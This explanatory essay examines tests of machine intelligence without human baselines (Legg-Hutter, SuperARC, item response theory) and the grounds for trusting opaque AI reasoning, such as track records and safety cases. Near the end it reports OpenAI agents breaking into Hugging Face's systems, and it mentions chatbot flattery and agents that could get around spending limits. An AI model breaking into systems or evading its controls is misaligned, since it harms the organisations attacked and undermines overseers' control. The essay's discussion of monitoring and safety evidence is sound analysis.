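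*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion of choosing a reference machine by some rule, such as taking the one with the fewest internal states. This would stop anyone from choosing a machine to favour a particular agent. However, a machine can work with fewer states if it has more symbols, so somebody still has to decide whether to count states or symbols.

A second weakness is that an agent could fail at nearly everything difficult and lose very little of its score. In the toy case, A wins on the first computer although it can play only one game, because that game counts for more than the other two combined. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* notes that almost all environments have a K above 100, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't.

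The measure also has to include a rule for how much early rewards count compared with later ones. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that averages 0.2 while it explores for 80 rounds and then earns 1 every time. After 100 rounds, the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, they have 900 and 936, so which agent is rated more intelligent depends on the number of rounds.

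Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because being certain that a program is the shortest requires knowing what all the shorter ones do. Some of those may run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that will. Researchers can only estimate K, for instance by finding a program that works and using its length as an upper limit.

Legg and Hutter removed people from the definition, so an agent could score highly with abilities and methods that nobody has ever seen. But calculating an actual score requires choosing a reference machine and a way of estimating K, and these choices can change the result.

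### A test based on compression

Hector Zenil of King's College London wanted a practical test that avoids human standards. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he objects that ARC's picture puzzles require a system to behave like a human, which doesn't necessarily make it intelligent. He prefers to test compression. Astronomers, for example, compressed long records of the planets' past positions into a few short rules that also predict their future positions.

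Zenil co-authored *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), a test published in *Nature Communications* in which AI models had to continue or explain sequences of digits. In one task, models built for forecasting had to predict the last digit of strings of 0s and 1s. When the strings had a simple underlying pattern, the best model was right 70% of the time, and two others were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. In another task, ChatGPT had to write programs that produce given sequences of numbers. Most of its correct programs simply printed the sequence.

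For the main test, the researchers asked language models for a formula that reproduces each of 100 short binary sequences. They put the answers into four groups. For 0101010101, a model could describe the pattern ("repeat 01 five times"), list the positions of the 1s, copy the string, or get it wrong. They combined the results into one score:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100.

Here ρ₁ is the share of answers that describe a pattern, ρ₂ the share that list positions, and ρ₃ the share that copy the sequence. Each δ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the answers are simpler than the sequences they reproduce.

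| Model | Describes a pattern | Lists positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini (older version) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can get worse at fundamental reasoning while they improve on tests designed around people.

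But a model could have scored above zero by copying every string, and models that write long working programs can presumably copy a short string of digits, so a zero doesn't measure the most they could do. The prompt was the simplest possible, and the newer models may have tried to find a formula and made mistakes, which scores lower than copying. It would help to ask the same models to copy the strings and to check a proposed formula before answering. GPT-5.4 Pro, a later model from the same family as GPT-5.2, found the proof for Erdős problem 1196, so if it also scored zero, the test would be missing something important.

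The ranking also depends on the numbers 10 and 100 in the formula. The researchers chose them to reward models that do more than copy, which is reasonable, but without them Gemini would score 0.762 for copying everything and GPT-4.5 only 0.419. The choice of weights therefore decides which model ranks higher, as it did with the two computers in the toy case.

The researchers' own method got the perfect score of 1 in the results. It searches for small programs that generate short pieces of a sequence and joins them. The researchers also use it to measure how complex the sequences and answers are, and they acknowledge that it does well by design. A fairer test would measure complexity in a way that none of the tested systems uses.

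Since exact complexity can't be computed, the method gives only an estimate. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues warn that it can rank sequences differently depending on the size of the pieces they are split into, and can miss patterns that cross from one piece to the next. In one passage they describe such estimates as less reliable for short sequences, but in another they describe them as most accurate for short sequences. They argue that the models failed so broadly that small measurement errors wouldn't matter.

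The researchers also left ordinary number sequences out of the main score. Models did much better on these, and the researchers think this is probably because the models had memorised formulas for familiar ones. That is plausible, but strings of 0s and 1s may also be harder for a language model to read, because it takes in text in chunks that can contain several digits. The scrambled alphabets raise the same problem, since a change meant to rule out memory may also have made the task harder in another way.

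SuperARC measures reasoning without a human baseline, and the researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well on it. They still refer to people when they describe the easiest number sequences as those whose pattern a person would easily recognise. The larger difficulty is that the test replaces the human standard with one particular theory of intelligence. The researchers say that a system could excel at the test and still lack common sense.

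### A fixed goal and different means

Biologists have another reason to want a definition of intelligence that isn't tied to people. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) starts from a definition attributed to the psychologist William James, that intelligence is "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". Under this definition, researchers can look for intelligence by blocking a system's usual route to a goal and seeing whether it finds another.

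One of their examples is the newt's kidney. A cross-section of one of its tubes normally contains eight to ten cells arranged around a channel. When researchers produce newts with extra copies of their genetic material, the cells are larger, and fewer of them form a tube of the usual size. If the cells are enormous, a single one bends around itself, leaving a channel in the middle. The cells thus produce the same result by a different mechanism.

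This approach requires neither human methods nor human levels of success. But an observer has to specify the goal, and can't check it by asking a newt's cells. An observer who specifies the wrong goal will mistake success at something else for failure. The definition also covers much more than reasoning. Few people would say that a kidney cell reaches its shape by drawing conclusions, even if it solves a problem.

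### Rating the task instead of the machine

A single score can hide how a system succeeds and fails, so some researchers prefer profiles that don't compare machines with people. *Machine Psychometrics*, by Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) of the company Evolutionairy AI, proposes a profile that records dispositions, such as how easily a system gives in to a user who is wrong. The profile also includes calibration, which is how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right about 80 times out of 100 when it says it is 80% sure. Measuring calibration requires no human baseline, but somebody has to know the right answers.

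José Hernández-Orallo, Lexin Zhou and their colleagues rate tasks by what they demand. Suppose a tax question needs a lot of knowledge and little logic, and a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers needs the reverse. If a test score combines the two, it is hard to tell why a model failed. If each question is rated separately for knowledge and logic, researchers can find the level at which a model begins to fail on each, and use this to predict how it will do on new questions.

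Psychologists have long used a related technique, item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues also suggest for their profiles. In its simplest form, the probability that someone with ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

When ability and difficulty are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 88% if the question is two units easier and falls to 12% if the question is two units harder.

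In this technique, a question's difficulty is usually estimated from the results of those who have tried it, so the rating depends on who they were. Adding two twenty-digit numbers would be rated very hard if the results came from people working in their heads, and trivial if they came from pocket calculators. A rating based on the task itself, such as the number of columns in the sum, looks more neutral because it stays the same whoever does the adding.

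How much a task demands depends partly on the method used. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100, for example, takes far less work if you pair them (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on) than if you keep a running total. Rating an addition problem by how many digits must be carried would mean little for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 without carrying. People who rate tasks tend to think of the methods they know, so their ratings can still take human reasoning as the standard even when no human results are used.

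This assumption can be tested, unlike the choice of a reference machine. Researchers can use the ratings to predict which new tasks a machine will fail, then check the predictions. If the predictions are good, the ratings capture something that affects the machine's performance as well as people's. If the machine keeps solving tasks with high ratings and failing ones with low ratings, it may be using a method that the raters didn't think of, and researchers can start looking for that method by studying the machine's mistakes.

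## When is it reasonable to trust reasoning that nobody can follow?

Anyone who gives an AI system a new task is predicting that it will succeed. People make such predictions about each other fairly well because they know which abilities usually go together. For example, someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. Freire and colleagues observe that people judge an AI system's suggestions much as they would a human adviser's. Judging them this way is safe only if the system's abilities go together in the same way as a person's.

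### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Volunteers estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 kinds of test on subjects from law to arithmetic.

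For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When they did change their estimate, their reasons were often easy to guess, but the model didn't always do what they expected. Some people saw Llama 2 calculate an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could do a sum with brackets and negative numbers, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football question, but not in another with almost the same wording.

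A more capable model can give more wrong answers in practice, because people choose what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first model soon learn its limits, give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. Users of the second assume it can do all three, and if they use it equally for each, a third of its answers are wrong.

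To look for this effect in real models, the researchers trained a program to predict people's estimates and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best when the researchers gave right and wrong answers equal weight, but worst when they gave wrong answers 99 times the weight, as a user might if a mistake could be dangerous.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. GPT-4 scored 0.379 out of 1 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392, but each score came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference may be due to chance. The low scores matter more than the ranking. With that weighting, a score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, so 0.38 or 0.39 means people would have given the model about a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. Real users see many answers and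 may learn to predict better than people who have seen only one.

### Easy questions, wrong answers

People also expect a system to fail on hard questions before it fails on easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this with 32 models from three families, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. They rated how hard people would find each question, using features such as the number of carries in a sum, and checked the ratings against volunteers' expectations. They put each question to the models in 15 different wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

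The models generally did worse on questions that people expected to find hard, but they also made mistakes on very easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe how a user might come to rely on a model that can add 50-digit numbers, then see it fail at "Add 3913 and 92". The same model might succeed if the user typed "3913 + 92 =" instead.

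Early models often failed to give any usable answer, so the user at least had a warning. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were right, and the participants frequently accepted wrong ones. This error was rare enough to make relying on the models fairly safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are quick to check.

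None of these 32 models was a reasoning model, but more recent models also fail on tasks where people don't expect them to. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. The three people tested, a small sample, all scored above 94% and averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on tests of reasoning and programming, scored 3.5%. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models solving spelling puzzles missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy.

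Training a model to reason may bring its difficulties closer to ours. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used code deliberately made hard to read. Four small reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as people, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47, while models without reasoning training showed almost no such tendency. These correlations are moderate, so many of the models' failures would still surprise a person. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' results with test-takers' error rates on a nationwide mathematics exam and found that extra time to reason changed which questions a model got right, as well as how many.

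The length of a model's reasoning can be a misleading sign of whether it is struggling. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that when models reason at greater length, the amount they write increasingly tracks how hard people find a problem rather than how likely the model is to fail. A short chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model has succeeded. Asking models to predict what people will find hard doesn't work well either. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of how hard students would find exam questions agreed more with other models' estimates than with students' actual results, and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1.

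### What an explanation does to confidence

Users could try to judge each answer by the explanation that comes with it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They gave 301 people questions with a language model's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants had no special knowledge of the topics, so they had to rely on what the model wrote. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, which users normally don't see.

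For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models' calculations contained information about how reliable the models were that their explanations did not convey.

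People also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and two of the three models got only about half of theirs right. Someone used to ordinary questions could reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

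In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling which answers were right. The wording also had a strong effect, so matching it to the model's own probability might help. When the researchers looked only at cases where phrases such as "I am not sure" did match that probability, people's confidence was more accurate. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, presumably because doubting one answer doesn't tell you which of the others is right.

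These models date from 2024 or earlier, but two later studies also found that people misjudge the systems they use. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people worked with GPT and Claude models after reading a description that sometimes belonged to a stronger or weaker model. Their ratings depended more on the description than on how the model performed. *Neural Transparency* (2025) asked people to predict how a chatbot would behave from the instructions they had written for it. Their predictions were better than chance, but they overestimated its desirable traits and underestimated its flattery.

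### Computations too long to check

If neither impressions nor explanations are reliable, one could insist on checking the reasoning itself. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, argued that this is sometimes impossible. He called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified, and essentially opaque if that person, given their nature, could never know them all. A network that uses 100 billion weights to produce a word does roughly 100 billion multiplications, so a person who checked one every second would need more than 3,000 years for each word.

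People can sometimes understand a process without following every step. Researchers didn't need to check every multiplication to explain how small networks add by rotation, because they found a simpler description of what the multiplications achieve. But no one has such a description for most of what a large model does.

Some philosophers think that trust doesn't require being able to follow the reasoning. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trusted their eyesight long before anyone knew how it worked. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to opaque computations. They think people can be justified in trusting the results if they have good reason to think the computation is reliable. Such reasons include a match between results and measurements, results that still hold after small changes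 in the assumptions, a history of success, and expert judgement.

In 2019, Alex John London made a similar case about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works, and theories about why a treatment ought to help have often proved wrong. London therefore thought that demanding explanations could do harm if it led doctors to choose a less accurate system. He thought it mattered more to test carefully how well the system works.

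The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin answered this kind of view in the same year by arguing that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read. She objected to adding an explanation to an opaque model afterwards, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. She also argued that people often don't have to choose between accuracy and clarity. For predicting whether someone will be arrested again, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences did about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial system that American courts use.

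Rudin's argument is strong where a readable model does the job equally well, because an opaque one then adds risk without benefit. But nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that proves theorems or repairs software, so for those tasks the choice is to trust an opaque system on other grounds or do without one. London's comparison also has limits, because aspirin is the same drug every time, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight.

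### What a thousand correct answers prove

If trust rests on a track record, it matters how much a record can show. Suppose a system has an error rate of p, and that errors occur independently. The chance that it gets 1,000 cases right in a row is

(1 − p)^1000.

If an AI system's true error rate were above about 0.3%, it would get 1,000 cases in a row right less than 5% of the time. A perfect run of 1,000 therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. In general, after n cases without an error, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3/n. A single error in 1,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.47%, and showing that the error rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without an error.

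Whether a 0.3% error rate is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the system is worth relying on only if it is right at least 99% of the time. A perfect record over 1,000 cases is good enough for that, and would be even if a wrong answer did up to about 330 times as much harm as a right one does good. It is nowhere near enough if a mistake could kill thousands of people.

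The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If a test contains 20 problems in 50 versions each, and the system gets either all versions of a problem right or none, the 1,000 answers count as only 20 independent cases, and the limit on the error rate is about 14%. For the same reason, a second model that agrees with the first may add little evidence. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

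The same system can also give different results on the same task. *Beyond accuracy* ran 12 models three times each on a task in automating medical assessment. Several were highly accurate in one run and failed completely in another, so a single test could have made them look excellent.

### Cases of the same kind

Even a long record of independent successes applies only to cases like those tested. A system might always fail on one unusual kind of case that makes up one in 10,000. A test of 1,000 cases would have a 90% chance of including none of that kind. If that kind later makes up one case in ten, the error rate rises from 0.01% to 10%, although the system hasn't changed.

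Using a system can change the conditions it was tested under. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A program that learned readable rules from hospital records produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the program to decide who could go home, they might have withheld the treatment that had saved those patients. Testing the program on more records of the same kind would have confirmed the rule. The researchers noticed the mistake because they could read the rule, and they decided not to use a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same thing.

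People know roughly when human methods fail. A teacher testing whether a child can add will include sums with several carries, because children forget to carry. This would be the wrong test for the method Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, which involves no carrying and goes wrong when the estimate of the total is slightly off. Someone who doesn't know a system's method can't tell which cases are difficult, and may leave them out of the test.

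People who can't follow a model's reasoning can't tell which changes to its input matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that when researchers reworded moral scenarios, models that had matched people's responses no longer did so consistently. It argues that we have no theoretical reason to expect a model that succeeds on a test to succeed on different inputs. That is probably too strong, since knowing that a network adds by a general method is a reason to expect it to handle new sums. But nobody has that kind of knowledge about most abilities of large models.

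Pachocki likewise writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how its models generalise, and that they may not generalise from human principles as a person would. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned. A person who thought it wrong to deceive the company's staff would probably also have hesitated to break into its computers.

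### Four grounds for trust

A track record is one of several kinds of evidence that can support trust in a system, and each has different requirements.

| Ground for trust | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable output | A check that is easier than the task and doesn't rely on the system | Results that take years to appear, or a check of the wrong thing |
| Tested reliability | Many independent cases with known answers, similar to future ones | New conditions, very rare errors, updated models |
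| Inspected internals | Tools that find the parts that matter, and people who can interpret them | Methods that the tools miss or nobody recognises |
| Readable reasoning | A task the model can't do without writing out its steps | Steps it doesn't write down, or text that misrepresents them |

Users need to know least about a system when they can check its output. If a system gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, a user can confirm the answer by multiplying them, however the system found them. Even a system that is wrong nine times out of ten can be useful for such tasks, because users can discard its mistakes. The same is true for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but not for most medical advice.

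When nobody can check a system's output, its tested reliability is usually the next best basis for trust, as long as conditions stay the same. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose tying each reliability profile to one field of use and one version of a system, and continuing to test the system after people start using it. This is inconvenient for a company that updates its models every few weeks, but past reliability may not hold when the system or its use changes.

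Inspecting a model or reading its reasoning is most useful for finding problems that tests miss, as the rule about asthma shows. These methods are less suited to proving that no problem exists, because researchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Reading the reasoning is also becoming less informative as models learn to do more of it without writing it down.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps most when they fail in different circumstances. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated. If both rely on the same plausible but wrong explanation, they may still miss 10%. A human reviewer and an AI reviewer who read the same persuasive text are therefore a weaker safeguard than either of them combined with a test that doesn't depend on the text.

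### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries already bring such evidence together in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

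A company that wants an AI agent to pay its invoices might claim in its safety case that the agent will never lose more than £10,000 in a day. The bank could enforce a daily limit of that amount, which would support the claim however the agent reasons. The company might also claim that fewer than one payment in 300 goes to the wrong account, and support this by checking 1,000 payments. An outside critic could ask whether any of those payments were for fraudulent invoices. If none were, the second claim doesn't cover fraud, although the bank's limit would still cap the losses from it.

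The example shows why the argument has to be about a specific context. Limits on what a system can do are often better evidence than anything known about its reasoning, but they work only if the system can't get around them. An agent that pays invoices probably can't change the bank's rules, but one that is better than most people at breaking into computers might be able to.

In September 2026, Pachocki called on researchers to build safety cases step by step as AI systems become more capable. He wants confidence in safety to limit how fast companies scale their systems. Their voluntary commitments would become widely required standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Outside enforcement matters because a developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing.

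He also admits that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, and suggests training monitors that examine a network's activations as well as its chain of thought. A developer would have to show that such a monitor detects dangerous reasoning that no person can read, which again requires test cases with known answers.
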